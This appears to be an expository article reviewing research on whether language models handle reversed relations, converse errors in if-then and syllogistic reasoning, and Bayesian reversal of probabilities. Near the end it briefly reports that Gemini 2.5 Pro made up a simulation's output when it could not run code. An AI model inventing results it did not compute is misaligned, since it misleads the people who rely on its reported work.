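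The two scores in each row add up to roughly 100%, as we would expect if the models' answers didn't depend on the definition they were given. A model that hasn't learned the usual meaning of "has part" would guess and score about 50% in both columns. If it has learned that meaning and always applies it, it will be right under the usual definition and wrong under the reversed one. Qi and colleagues similarly suggest that larger models rely more on patterns memorised in training. The trend was not universal, since the larger of two Claude models did better than the smaller one on reversed definitions.

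Qi and colleagues also replaced names like "has part" with the neutral label "relation R". GPT-4's scores on reversed definitions rose to 56% and 51% on the two tasks, so it no longer favoured the wrong answer but was still close to guessing. With the same label and the usual definition, it scored over 94%. GPT-4 probably also tended to read the notation from left to right, as a subject followed by its object, whatever the label. Worked examples with step-by-step reasoning and a reminder about word order raised its score to 93% for translating notation into sentences, but only to 53% for translating sentences into notation.

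These models are more than three years old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. But the experiment still shows that knowing a relation's direction is different from being able to set that knowledge aside. GPT-4 almost always distinguished "has a part" from "is a part of" under the usual definition.

### Naming the relation in each direction

Efeoglu and Paschke used 5,457 sentences and 27 relation labels to test whether models could name a relation in either direction. One sentence mentions "Niels Bohr and his son Aage". The expected answer was "child" for the relation from Aage to Niels Bohr and "father" for the relation from Niels Bohr to Aage. Each question offered both labels and an unrelated one as choices.

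The sentences came from two existing datasets, FewRel and TekGen, which call one item in each sentence the head and the other the tail. In this example, Aage is the head. The table shows FewRel results for five small open models, with and without a description of each label in the prompt. The scores are macro-F1, which combines how often a model's labels were right with how many of the right labels it found, weighting each relation equally.

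| Model | Head to tail, no descriptions | Tail to head, no descriptions | Head to tail, with descriptions | Tail to head, with descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.7% | 67.3% | 47.3% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.7% | 52.9% | 32.0% | 67.5% |
| Flan-T5 XL | 36.6% | 47.7% | 40.2% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 2.7% | 24.9% | 69.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.3% | 2.0% | 14.4% | 11.8% |

Llama's scores differed by 43 points between the two directions, and adding descriptions almost eliminated the gap. For Qwen2.5, adding descriptions created a 45-point gap. Familiar names do not explain Llama's gap, which was just as large when "XXX" and "YYY" replaced the names. On TekGen, the two directions differed significantly only when the names were masked, but head to tail was then the easier direction.

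The two directions require different labels, so Llama's better results in one direction don't establish that it understands relations better that way. A model that preferred the label "father" to "child" would do better from Niels Bohr to Aage even if it had no trouble with direction.

The labels are also ambiguous. In Wikidata, "father" links a person to that person's father, so the relation from Aage to Niels Bohr would be "father", not "child". The descriptions in the prompts follow Wikidata and define "child" as "subject has object as biological, foster, and/or adoptive child". If Aage is the subject, that makes Niels Bohr his child, so a model that followed the description in this example would be marked wrong. This ambiguity might also explain some of the scores near zero, since a model that always used Wikidata's convention for such labels would be wrong in both directions. Answers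 in the wrong format could also produce scores near zero. The results show that these models are sensitive to labels and wording, but they are weak evidence about whether the models understand direction.

### Word meanings in both orders

A stricter test counts an answer as correct only if the model gets both directions right for the same pair. In *Evaluating Semantic Relation Knowledge through Bidirectional Relation Prediction from Gloss Pairs*, Cao, Nohejl and Yanaka (2026) applied this test to three relations between word meanings: opposites (day and night), kinds (bird and animal) and parts (leg and body). The first relation is symmetric and the other two are asymmetric. The models received dictionary definitions instead of the words, so they could not rely on which words often appear together. A model chose one of five labels for a pair of definitions, then chose again with the order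 reversed. The correct label stays the same for opposites but changes to its inverse for kinds and parts.

They tested 17 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, on 3,069 pairs in five languages, with reasoning switched off. On average, the models got both orders right for 50% of opposites, 22% of kinds and 3% of parts. A simple classifier trained on the definitions beat every language model on parts, so the definitions contain useful clues. However, the classifier was trained for this task, unlike the language models.

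The errors on kinds are the most relevant to reversal. For 39% of these pairs, models labelled only one order correctly. In 68% of those cases, they gave both orders the same label, which amounts to saying that a bird is a kind of animal and an animal is a kind of bird. If they had picked the wrong label at random, this would have happened 25% of the time, because one of the four wrong labels repeats the other answer.

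Cao, Nohejl and Yanaka suggest that the models have limited knowledge of direction. But a model that chose one label regardless of order would produce the same result, and the models did seem to favour certain labels. They often mistook kinds for opposites, which makes their 50% score on opposites less impressive, because a model that called everything an opposite would score 100% on them. The test also had only 78 pairs of opposites and no human scores for comparison. People are not fully consistent about symmetric relations either. *Math Natural Language Inference* notes that people who labelled an earlier set of sentences did worse than language models at marking contradictions the same way in both orders.

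Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, looked for these relations, and for synonyms, inside three language models. A model represents each word as a vector, which is a list of numbers. They trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict the relation between two words from their vectors. For each relation r, the probe computes a score for the words w and v:

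z_r(w, v) = e_wᵀ W_r e_v

Here e_w and e_v are the vectors of the two words, and W_r is a learned matrix. The probe predicts the relation with the highest score. Swapping the words has the same effect as transposing W_r, which exchanges its rows and columns. A matrix that equals its transpose gives the same score in both orders, which suits a symmetric relation. The matrices for a relation and its inverse can be transposes of each other.

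The probe could therefore have represented direction perfectly, but it mostly failed to learn it. The researchers measured how often it named the right relation in one order and the inverse in the other, then subtracted the result for a probe trained on random vectors. The highest score was 0.18 out of a possible 1, for kinds in Llama-3.1-8B. Parts scored at most 0.07, and synonyms at most 0.02. Opposites scored at most 0.05 in the language models, but 0.12 with an older type of word vector that ignores context.

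Asymmetric relations mostly did better here, whereas opposites did best in the test with definitions. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the probe has to recognise a relation before it can get the direction right. A low score for synonyms may mean only that the probe could not recognise them. A probe is also limited to two word vectors, while a model answering a question can use the whole prompt, so these scores do not show that a model would get direction wrong if asked. Together, the two studies do not show that models generally handle either symmetric or asymmetric relations better.

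### What small open models can show

Much of this evidence comes from small models with open weights, because they take little compute to run and probing requires access to a model's internal vectors. Tests on these models can show that a type of error exists and help explain how it arises, but they can't show how often the strongest models make it, because results can change greatly with size. In the test with definitions, for example, the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 scored 0.05 on kinds, while the 31-billion-parameter version scored 0.71, where 1 would be perfect.

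Extrapolating can also go wrong in the other direction, since larger models did worse in ConvRe. Errors that appear in models of every size are the most likely to affect frontier models. Errors on parts are an example, and the two GPT-5.6 models scored only 0.01 and 0.18 there. But both had to answer with a single digit and without reasoning, which is not how people normally use them. Reasoning nearly closed GPT-5's recall gap in the tests by Calderon and colleagues, and it could plausibly help here too. A model could first work out that every bird is an animal but not every animal is a bird, and then choose its label.

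None of these studies tested a frontier model on relations where the original sentence doesn't settle whether the swapped one is true, and let it answer that the swapped sentence might be true or false. Current models would probably recognize that "Ann loves Bob" doesn't settle whether Bob loves Ann, since people have written so much about unrequited love. A better test would use less familiar relations, such as one company supplying another or one protein activating another, where a model has probably read fewer examples of the relation holding in both directions and in only one.

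## If-then and "all" statements

An if-then statement can be true whether or not its converse is, just as Ann can love Bob whether or not Bob loves Ann. This is easy to overlook, partly because people who say "if" often mean the converse as well.

### Four arguments from one statement

In "If Ann is in Paris, she is in France", the part after "if" is the antecedent and the rest is the consequent. In classical logic, the statement and its converse are each false in only one case:

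| Ann is in Paris | Ann is in France | If in Paris, then in France | If in France, then in Paris | Where she might be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | True | Paris |
| True | False | False | True | Nowhere |
| False | True | True | False | Lyon |
| False | False | True | True | London |

Suppose the original statement is true and we learn one more fact about Ann. There are four conclusions we might draw:

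| Argument | New fact | Conclusion | Where she might be | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | She is in Paris | She is in France | Paris | Yes |
| Modus tollens | She is not in France | She is not in Paris | London | Yes |
| Affirming the consequent | She is in France | She is in Paris | Paris or Lyon | No |
| Denying the antecedent | She is not in Paris | She is not in France | Lyon or London | No |

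Lyon is the counterexample to both invalid arguments. Both would be valid if we also knew the converse, that anyone in France is in Paris. Affirming the consequent applies modus ponens to the converse, and denying the antecedent applies modus tollens to it, so both make the same error of assuming the converse is true.

### Which "all", "no" and "some" statements can be swapped

Traditional logic studies four kinds of statement about two classes, A and B. The terms can be swapped in two of them:

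| Statement | In terms of sets | Swapped statement | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No A are B | A ∩ B is empty | No B are A | Yes |
| Some A are B | A ∩ B is not empty | Some B are A | Yes |
| All A are B | A \ B is empty | All B are A | No |
| Some A are not B | A \ B is not empty | Some B are not A | No |

The first two statements are about the overlap of the classes, A ∩ B, which is the same whichever class comes first. The other two are about A \ B, the members of A that are outside B. Swapping the terms gives B \ A, which is a different set. For example, some mammals are not dogs, but every dog is a mammal.

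"All A are B" implies the weaker reversal "some B are A", as long as at least one A exists. If all dogs are mammals, some mammals are dogs. But "all unicorns are horned animals" does not imply that some horned animals are unicorns, because there are no unicorns. Traditional logic assumes the classes have members, while modern logic does not, so a test of these inferences has to state which convention it uses.

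"All A are B" means "if something is an A, it is a B", so inferring "all B are A" from it is another form of the converse error.

### When speakers mean the converse

A parent who says "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you $50" has not said what happens if the child doesn't mow it. Most children would expect no money, and they would usually be right. If the parent meant to pay anyway, there would be no reason to mention the lawn. If tidying a bedroom also earned $50, a helpful parent would probably have said so.

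Linguists use the term "conditional perfection" for this strengthening of "if" to "if and only if". Listeners infer it from what the speaker probably meant, and the speaker can cancel it. The parent can add "and I'll also pay you if you wash the car" without contradicting the first offer. A speaker can't cancel a logical consequence this way, because denying it would contradict the original statement.

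Other uses of "if" don't invite this inference. "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven" normally means there is pizza whether or not the listener is hungry. Linguists call such sentences biscuit conditionals.

*Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of conditional on 313 people and 25 models, in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. In one example, Mary has said, "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get €50", and the lawn has not been mowed. The question was whether, based on what Mary says, Paul got the money. People gave the expected answer, "no", more than 88% of the time. For biscuit conditionals, people concluded 57% of the time that the pizza was there even though the person was not hungry.

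Most models interpreted "if" the same way in both kinds of sentence. Eight, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, treated it as "if and only if". Llama gave the expected answer for 97% of sentences like the lawn offer but only 17% of biscuit conditionals. Another twelve, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, followed the truth table, on which a false antecedent doesn't determine whether the consequent is true. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the twelve, gave the expected answer for 11% of sentences like the lawn offer and 3% of biscuit conditionals.

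The scoring treats the stricter models harshly, since the question is what follows from Mary's words, and strictly speaking they don't settle whether Paul was paid. The human figure may also be somewhat too high, because a person who answers "no" might mean only that Mary's words don't establish that he was paid. A better answer than "yes" or "no" would be that Paul probably got nothing, unless he earned the money in some other way.

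The same distinction matters when someone asks a model about a rule. A shop sign that reads "If you have a receipt, we will refund you" suggests that customers without one get no refund, but the full policy may allow other proof of purchase. A model asked about the sign should say that a customer without a receipt probably won't get a refund, but that the sign doesn't rule one out.

### When even the contrapositive is doubtful

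Inferring the contrapositive, "if not B then not A", from "if A then B" is safe for "all" statements but less safe for the everyday "if". *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang, 2024) gives a counterexample from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. On a drizzly day, someone might reasonably say, "If it's raining, it's not raining hard". The contrapositive is "If it's raining hard, it's not raining", which is absurd.

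A popular explanation for why contraposition can fail is that "if A then B" concerns only some of the situations in which A is true. Someone who says "If it rained, it didn't rain hard" on a drizzly day has only light rain in mind, but the contrapositive, "If it rained hard, it didn't rain," concerns heavy rain. Unstated exceptions can also make contraposition fail. "If you strike the match, it will light" assumes a dry match, so "If it doesn't light, you didn't strike it" is false when you strike a wet one. Biscuit conditionals such as "If you're hungry, there's food in the oven" can't be contraposed either, since an empty oven doesn't mean that you aren't hungry.

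The rain example isn't a counterexample to modus tollens, because modus tollens starts from a fact, whereas the contrapositive starts from a supposition. If it is in fact raining hard, then "If it's raining, it's not raining hard" was false and can't serve as a premise. More generally, if "if A then B" is true and B is false, A can't be true, because B would then be true by modus ponens.

But even modus tollens becomes doubtful when the consequent contains a word like "must". Suppose the dog Fido is either inside or outside, and we don't know which. If he is not inside, he must be outside. It is false that he must be outside, since he might be inside. Yet we can't conclude that he is inside. The "must" here describes what we can be sure of, and we can't infer where Fido is from the fact that we are unsure.

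This affects how to read the results in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025), which compared reasoning about obligations with reasoning about certainty and counted modus tollens as valid for both. It is valid for obligations: if first-year students must submit assignments and Mia doesn't have to, she is not a first-year student. GPT-4o accepted 92% of such if-then arguments. The certainty arguments had the same form as the one about Fido, and GPT-4o accepted only 37% of them, or 8% when it reasoned step by step. The paper counts these rejections as errors, but many may be correct according to the analysis by Holliday and colleagues.

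*In Defence of the Material Conditional* (Gheorghiu, 2026) argues that the truth table does fit ordinary "if" in statements of regular patterns, such as "If the barometer needle falls, there will be a storm". Such a statement means that the second event happens whenever the first does. Read that way, it supports its contrapositive, because a day without a storm can't be a day when the needle fell. Real barometers are sometimes wrong, though, and the contrapositive is less reliable when a pattern holds only most of the time, as the next section explains.

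The models that Holliday and colleagues tested mostly rejected contrapositives like the one about rain, as people do. Rejecting them is not necessarily a failure of logic, so a fair test of contraposition should use statements that have no unstated exceptions, such as "If a number is divisible by four, it is even".

### How often models accept the converse

Holliday and colleagues tested 29 models on several forms of the converse error. In one question, they gave the model "If Mary was at the wedding, then Sue was at the wedding" and asked whether it could infer the converse. In others, they added that Sue was there, or that Mary was not, and asked what followed. They used 20 examples of each pattern and another 20 with invented words, such as "If the flugel was blimmed, then the flugel was zargled".

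The table shows overall accuracy for some of these models. Guessing would give 50%. More than a third of the question types tested for a converse error. The others tested valid inferences and reasoning with "might" and "must".

| Model | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 89.5% | 90.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 87.2% | 91.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3% | 87.7% |
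| GPT-4o | 79.7% | 88.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 74.0% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (0125) | 57.3% | 74.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.2% | 70.3% |

These scores are at best a rough guide to the converse error. Even the strongest models wrongly accepted some arguments with "might" and "must", which lowered their totals. For example, they inferred from "the keys might be upstairs and might be downstairs" that the keys might be in both places. The wording of the question also affected the answers. Asking whether an argument was "logically valid" made some models accept fewer fallacies, but made some accept fewer valid arguments too.

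All these models are now at least two years old. More recent evidence comes mainly from syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion, usually about "all", "no" or "some". *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2026) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms, 76 valid and 84 invalid. Six models scored above 95%.

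Overall accuracy hides the difference between accepting bad arguments and rejecting good ones. The published precision and recall make it possible to work out both:

| Model | Valid arguments accepted | Invalid arguments accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 92% | Under 1% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 94.5% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 9% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Instruct | 89% | 29% |
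| Gemma 3 27B | 93% | 54% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16% | 2% |

A converse error is only one way a syllogism can be invalid, but any model that makes one has accepted an invalid argument. The best models accepted almost no invalid arguments on this test, so they made almost no converse errors. Gemma 3 accepted over half the invalid arguments, while the small Llama model avoided fallacies mainly by rejecting nearly every argument.

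Only one of the studies, *Do Diagrams Help Large Language Models Reason?* (Ando and Mineshima, 2026), labelled the problems where reversing a premise would lead to the wrong answer. It tested two older models on 285 syllogisms, including "All B are A. No B are C. Therefore, no C are A". The premises don't settle this conclusion, but it seems to follow if we wrongly reverse "all B are A" to "all A are B", because no B is a C.

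Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 84.2% of these conversion problems correctly, almost the same as its 84.6% on the rest. GPT-4o-mini scored 52.6%, against 69.9% on the rest. Ando and Mineshima conclude that the models often make conversion errors. But the right answer to every conversion problem was that the premises don't settle the conclusion, and both models were bad at giving that answer in general. The percentages imply the following counts:

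| Model | Conversion problems correct | Other problems the premises don't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16 of 19 (84%) | 44 of 76 (58%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10 of 19 (53%) | 14 of 76 (18%) |

Both models did better on the conversion problems than on similar problems. Their mistakes may therefore come from a tendency to avoid answering that a conclusion is unsettled, whether or not they also tend to reverse "all". Nineteen problems are too few for a firm conclusion. Diagrams of the premises help people avoid reversing "all", but they didn't help the models. With overlapping circles, Claude got 14 of the 19 problems right and GPT-4o-mini got 7.

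The study of obligations and certainty by Ozeki and colleagues also tested both versions of the converse error, affirming the consequent and denying the antecedent, but its figures for them are unreliable. For every model and prompt, its tables give the two errors the same score as each other, while the text describes worse results for denying the antecedent. At least one set of scores is probably a copying mistake.

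These results are hard to compare with human performance. Psychologists have long found that many people affirm the consequent or deny the antecedent, at rates that vary with content and wording. But Holliday and colleagues compared models with expert judgments and left experiments on people for later work. Among these studies, only Morosi and colleagues gave people and models the same if-then problems. Their figure of more than 88% is not a plain error rate, because denying the antecedent is usually sensible when the if-then statement is an offer of payment. The best models seem less prone to converse errors than most people on abstract problems, but a direct comparison would need the same problems, instructions and answer options for both.

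### When the conclusion is believable

A model can also accept an invalid argument because it already believes the conclusion. Poddar and colleagues give two arguments of the same form:

- All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore, roses are flowers.
- All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. Therefore, mice are insects.

Both arguments affirm the consequent. A model that accepts both has probably made an error of form by reversing "all". A model that accepts only the one about roses is probably relying on background knowledge about roses and mice. Psychologists call this belief bias, and it is common in people. Versions with invented words, such as "glorps" and "blargs", help distinguish the two errors.

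Twelve of the 14 models were more accurate when the validity of an argument matched the believability of its conclusion. The average gap was 11 points, and it was under 2 points for the four most accurate models. However, the measure is flawed. It counts conclusions with invented words as unbelievable, so most matching cases are invalid arguments and most conflicting cases are valid ones. The published totals imply that a model that rejected every argument would score 78% on matching cases and 26% on conflicting ones. It would show a gap of 52 points even though it ignored content. Llama 3.2 3B had the largest reported gap, at 47 points, and it rejected nearly every argument.

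Ando and Mineshima provide clearer evidence that content matters, because they treated abstract problems as a separate group. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 96% when the terms were letters, 86% when the statements were plausible and 79% when they were implausible. GPT-4o-mini scored 82%, 76% and 57%. These figures cover all the problems, so they don't show how much content affected accuracy on the conversion problems.

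Newer models still make occasional mistakes of this kind. A 2026 task at SemEval, a yearly competition in language processing, scored systems on how well they judged syllogisms and how much the content affected their judgments. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Muhamad, Lopo et al., 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash judged 98.4% of the English arguments correctly without help. Its errors included accepting two invalid arguments because their conclusions were plausible, and rejecting two valid ones, apparently because of phrases like "a number of".

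Muhamad and colleagues removed these errors by splitting the work between Gemini and an ordinary program. Gemini replaced the terms in each argument with letters, and the program checked the result against a list of the 24 valid forms of syllogism, out of 256 possible ones. This raised accuracy to 100% in English. On a multilingual test, where Gemini alone scored 96.9%, the method also reached 100% once Gemini translated words like "all" and "some" into English. The program stores "all A are B" and "all B are A" as different forms, so a converse error could enter only during the rewriting, if Gemini put the letters in the wrong order. The method suits syllogisms, which have a short list of valid forms, but it would be harder to apply to ordinary arguments with unstated premises.

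### What step-by-step reasoning changes

In tests by Holliday and colleagues, all 29 models were more accurate when asked to reason before answering, and weaker models gained the most. Reasoning can expose the converse error if the model thinks of a case like Lyon, where the original statement is true and its converse is false. But the best models still scored only about 90%, and the gains were measured across all the inferences together, so they don't show how many converse errors remained.

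Poddar and colleagues found that step-by-step prompts corrected about as many answers as they made wrong (374 and 389 out of 6,720). This is only weak evidence that reasoning doesn't help, because the same prompt also told models to respond with exactly one word, which may have kept some from writing out steps. Others, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, could reason before answering regardless of the prompt. Avoiding the converse error also doesn't seem to require explicit reasoning, since Kimi-K2-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, accepted only 3% of the invalid arguments.

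Training models to reason may also make them read "if" more literally. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando et al., 2026) compared four reasoning models with three others on 200 short arguments. The reasoning models were nearly perfect on modus ponens and modus tollens. But they also accepted almost every argument like "2 + 2 isn't 5, so if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside." This is valid under the truth table for "if", which counts an if-then statement with a false antecedent as true, but most people would reject it. When the prompt asked for an everyday reading, two of the models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, still gave answers that matched formal logic about as often as everyday judgment.

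The study did not test affirming the consequent. A model that interprets "if" strictly by the truth table should avoid that error, but it may miss what a speaker means by "If you mow the lawn, I'll pay you". Morosi and colleagues found no overall difference between reasoning models and others, so a literal reading may depend more on the particular model than on whether it reasons.

Reasoning can also make a model too quick to reject arguments. Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking accepted under 1% of the invalid syllogisms in the test by Poddar and colleagues, but it also rejected 57% of the valid ones. *Socrates or Smartypants* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models checking everyday English sentences for fallacies often overanalysed them and reported fallacies that were not there. A test of the converse error should therefore include valid arguments too, so that a model can't pass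 by rejecting everything.

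## Conditional probabilities

Everyday rules usually have exceptions. Most people with flu have a fever, but some don't, so "if you have flu, you have a fever" works better as a probability than as a strict rule. Reversing a probability takes more information than reversing a fact.

### Bayes' rule

In symbols, the probability of A given B, P(A|B), and the probability of B given A, P(B|A), are:

P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

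P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

By the second equation, P(A and B) equals P(B|A) × P(A). Putting that into the first equation gives Bayes' rule:

P(A|B) = P(B|A) × P(A) / P(B)

To get P(A|B) from P(B|A), we multiply by P(A)/P(B). The two differ unless A and B are equally probable, or never occur together, since both conditional probabilities are then zero.

They can differ a great deal. Suppose a medical test gives a positive result for 90% of people who have a disease and for 9% of people who don't. The table shows what happens when 10,000 people take it, first where the disease is rare and then where half of them have it:

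| | 1% have the disease | 50% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 100 | 5,000 |
| Positive results among them | 90 | 4,500 |
| People without the disease | 9,900 | 5,000 |
| Positive results among them | 891 | 450 |
| Chance that a positive result means disease | 90 in 981, or 9% | 4,500 in 4,950, or 91% |

The test is equally good in both columns. When the disease is rare, false alarms outnumber correct positive results by about ten to one because so many of the people tested are healthy. When half the people have the disease, the reversed probability of 91% is almost the same as the original 90%, because about half the people also test positive. A doctor who confused the two probabilities would hardly notice the mistake in a clinic where half the patients have the disease, but would badly mislead patients in a screening programme where few do.

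### Evidence runs both ways

Dividing both sides of Bayes' rule by P(A) gives an equation that is symmetric:

P(A|B) / P(A) = P(B|A) / P(B)

The left side is the factor by which learning B changes the probability of A, and the right side is the factor by which learning A changes the probability of B. *Two base rates, two weights* (Shavit, 2026) uses the standard name for this factor, "lift". In the earlier example of a town with flu, learning that a person had flu raised the probability of a fever from 8% to 80%, and learning that a person had a fever raised the probability of flu from 2% to 20%. Both rose by a factor of ten, but a person with a fever still probably didn't have flu.

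So a model can safely go from "flu makes a fever more likely" to "a fever makes flu more likely".

Bayes' rule is often easier to use with odds, which compare the probability of A with the probability of not-A:

odds of A after learning B = odds of A before × P(B|A) / P(B|not A)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, and it measures how strongly B favours A. For the medical test it is 90% divided by 9%, or 10. If 1% of people have the disease, a positive result changes the odds from 1:99 to 10:99, a probability of about 9%. If half of people have it, the same result changes the odds from 1:1 to 10:1, a probability of about 91%. The evidence is equally strong in both cases, and only the starting odds differ.

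### Why "usually" has no contrapositive

A strict rule implies its contrapositive, but a rule that holds most of the time may not. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 letters have the right address and 90% of those arrive the next day, while letters with the wrong address never do. "If a letter has the right address, it will probably arrive the next day" is then true, but its contrapositive, "If a letter doesn't arrive the next day, it probably has the wrong address", is false. Of the 109 letters that don't arrive the next day, 99 have the right address and only 10, or about 9%, have the wrong one.

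If every letter with the right address arrived the next day, the contrapositive would always hold. When 10% of them are delayed, it fails because wrong addresses are even rarer than ordinary delays. A missing letter still raises the probability of a wrong address from 1% to 9%, but, as with the converse, the evidence isn't strong enough to make the conclusion probable.

### Doctors and prosecutors

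The inverse fallacy, the counterpart in probability of the converse error, is the mistake of taking P(A|B) to be P(B|A). *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* retells a well-known case from a 1978 study by Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys, who asked doctors and medical students about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test that wrongly gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Nearly half said that someone with a positive result had a 95% chance of having the disease. The right answer is about 2%, because for every person with the disease, about 50 healthy people test positive. Those who said 95% probably assumed that, because 5% of healthy people test positive, 5% of people who test positive are healthy.

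Psychologists call the broader tendency to give too little weight to how common something is "base-rate neglect". Shavit points out that Bayes' rule involves two base rates, P(A) and P(B), and that people can neglect either. Suppose one symptom occurs 24 times, 18 of them with a certain disease, and another occurs 8 times, 6 of them with the disease. The symptoms predict the disease equally well, at 75%. Someone who only counts how often each symptom occurs with the disease will think the first is three times as good a sign.

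People rarely ignore base rates completely. In a classic experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, people read a description of a man who liked carpentry and mathematical puzzles and was drawn from a group of engineers and lawyers. Their estimates of the chance that he was an engineer barely changed with the number of engineers in the group. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) repeated the question with a much larger sample and found an average estimate of 52% when 30 of the 100 people were engineers and 68% when 70 were. This difference is still too small. If the description justifies raising the estimate from 30% to 52%, it also justifies raising it from 70% to about 86%.

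In court, the same mistake is called the prosecutor's fallacy. Suppose blood at a crime scene has a profile that one person in 10,000 shares, and the defendant matches it. A prosecutor might argue that the defendant has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being innocent. But in a city with a million possible suspects, about 100 innocent people would match too. Without other evidence, the defendant is very probably one of them.

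*The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) considers how expert witnesses can avoid the prosecutor's fallacy. Older advice was to state the probability of guilt, but this requires an opinion on the other evidence, which is for the judge and jury to assess. Experts can give the likelihood ratio instead, but people can reverse that too. If a blood match is 10,000 times more likely when the blood is the defendant's than when it is a random stranger's, it doesn't follow that the blood is 10,000 times more likely to be the defendant's than someone else's.

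Hospitals face a similar problem when many patients die during one nurse's shifts. Such a cluster may be very unlikely to happen by chance, but nurses who murder patients are also very rare. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (2022) therefore recommends using Bayes' rule to compare the explanations.

### Do models' probabilities fit together?

Many studies of language models test only whether their probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability when taken together. A model can pass some of these tests without reversing anything. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 and three older or smaller models for the chances of events such as rain or cold on a random day in England. They then combined the answers in ways that should give zero, such as:

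P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

The results were often above zero, as they are for people. One explanation is that models pull every estimate towards 50%. If a model reports (1 − 2k)p + k when the true probability is p, the expression above equals k instead of zero. In expressions that add as many terms as they subtract, the extra k's cancel, so the result would still be zero. The errors for these expressions were much smaller. Larger models were more coherent. The study used no conditional probabilities, so it did not test for the inverse fallacy.

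Later results depend heavily on whether a model can see its earlier answers. In *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, Freedman and Toni (2025) asked GPT-4o separately for the probabilities of claims and their negations. For 82% of the claims, the sum of the two probabilities differed from 100% by more than five points. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) found that GPT-5's totals were almost exactly 100%, while people's were off by about 25 points on average. But GPT-5 could see its last seven answers, so it could sometimes get the second probability by subtracting the first from 100%. It also rated "A and B" as more likely than A or B alone in 19% of cases, compared with 58% for people.

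Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, compared models' answers to related questions asked in separate chats and in a single chat. They looked for sets of answers that would let someone bet against the model and be certain to win. For example, a model that gives 60% to one outcome and 50% to the only alternative should be willing to pay $1.10 for a pair of bets that always returns $1. In separate chats, more than half of the sets allowed this in almost every test. In a single chat, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

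Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked each question separately and still found high coherence in the best models. The test uses the law of total probability, which breaks a probability down into cases. In one item, newspapers disagree about whether a factory will close, and one of them, the Gazette, may be careful or careless. Given the evidence, there is a 25.8% chance that the Gazette is careful. The factory has an 11.4% chance of closing if it is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless. The overall chance of closing must therefore be:

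0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Seven current models gave each of these probabilities without seeing their other answers. On average, direct answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were within 2 percentage points of the totals implied by their other answers. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, was the least coherent. Most models had more trouble when the evidence used words like "usually" instead of numbers.

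This tests coherence rather than reversal, because a model that badly misjudged whether the Gazette was careful could still pass if it used the same wrong figure throughout. But Potash also compared the answers with the true probabilities, and some of those require Bayes' rule. In one type of item, a model learns how often each of three faults produces certain symptoms, and has to work out which fault a machine with those symptoms probably has. When the prompt stated all the numbers, every model's answers to the artificial items were almost exactly right. Most models answered only five items of each type, but the results are still good evidence that current models can reverse a probability when they have the numbers and can reason first.

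### Can models reverse a probability?

Filbry and colleagues tested reversal more thoroughly with ProteinWorld, a set of problems about invented proteins. The prompt gives how common each of eight classes of protein is and how likely each experimental result is for each class. The model gets some results and has to give the probability of each class.

Without reasoning, all five open models tested did poorly. Their final probability for the correct class was, on average, at least 30 points lower than that of an ideal reasoner that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, the three models that supported it came close to the exact answers, and their remaining errors were mostly slips in arithmetic. In a harder version that required a computer simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly matched the ideal reasoner when it could run code, but made up the simulation's output when it couldn't.

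The models' failures when they answer without reasoning don't show that they commit the inverse fallacy. The scores measure how far an answer is from the right one, so they don't distinguish a model that ignored the base rates from one that used them but multiplied wrong, as most people would if they did these calculations in their heads.

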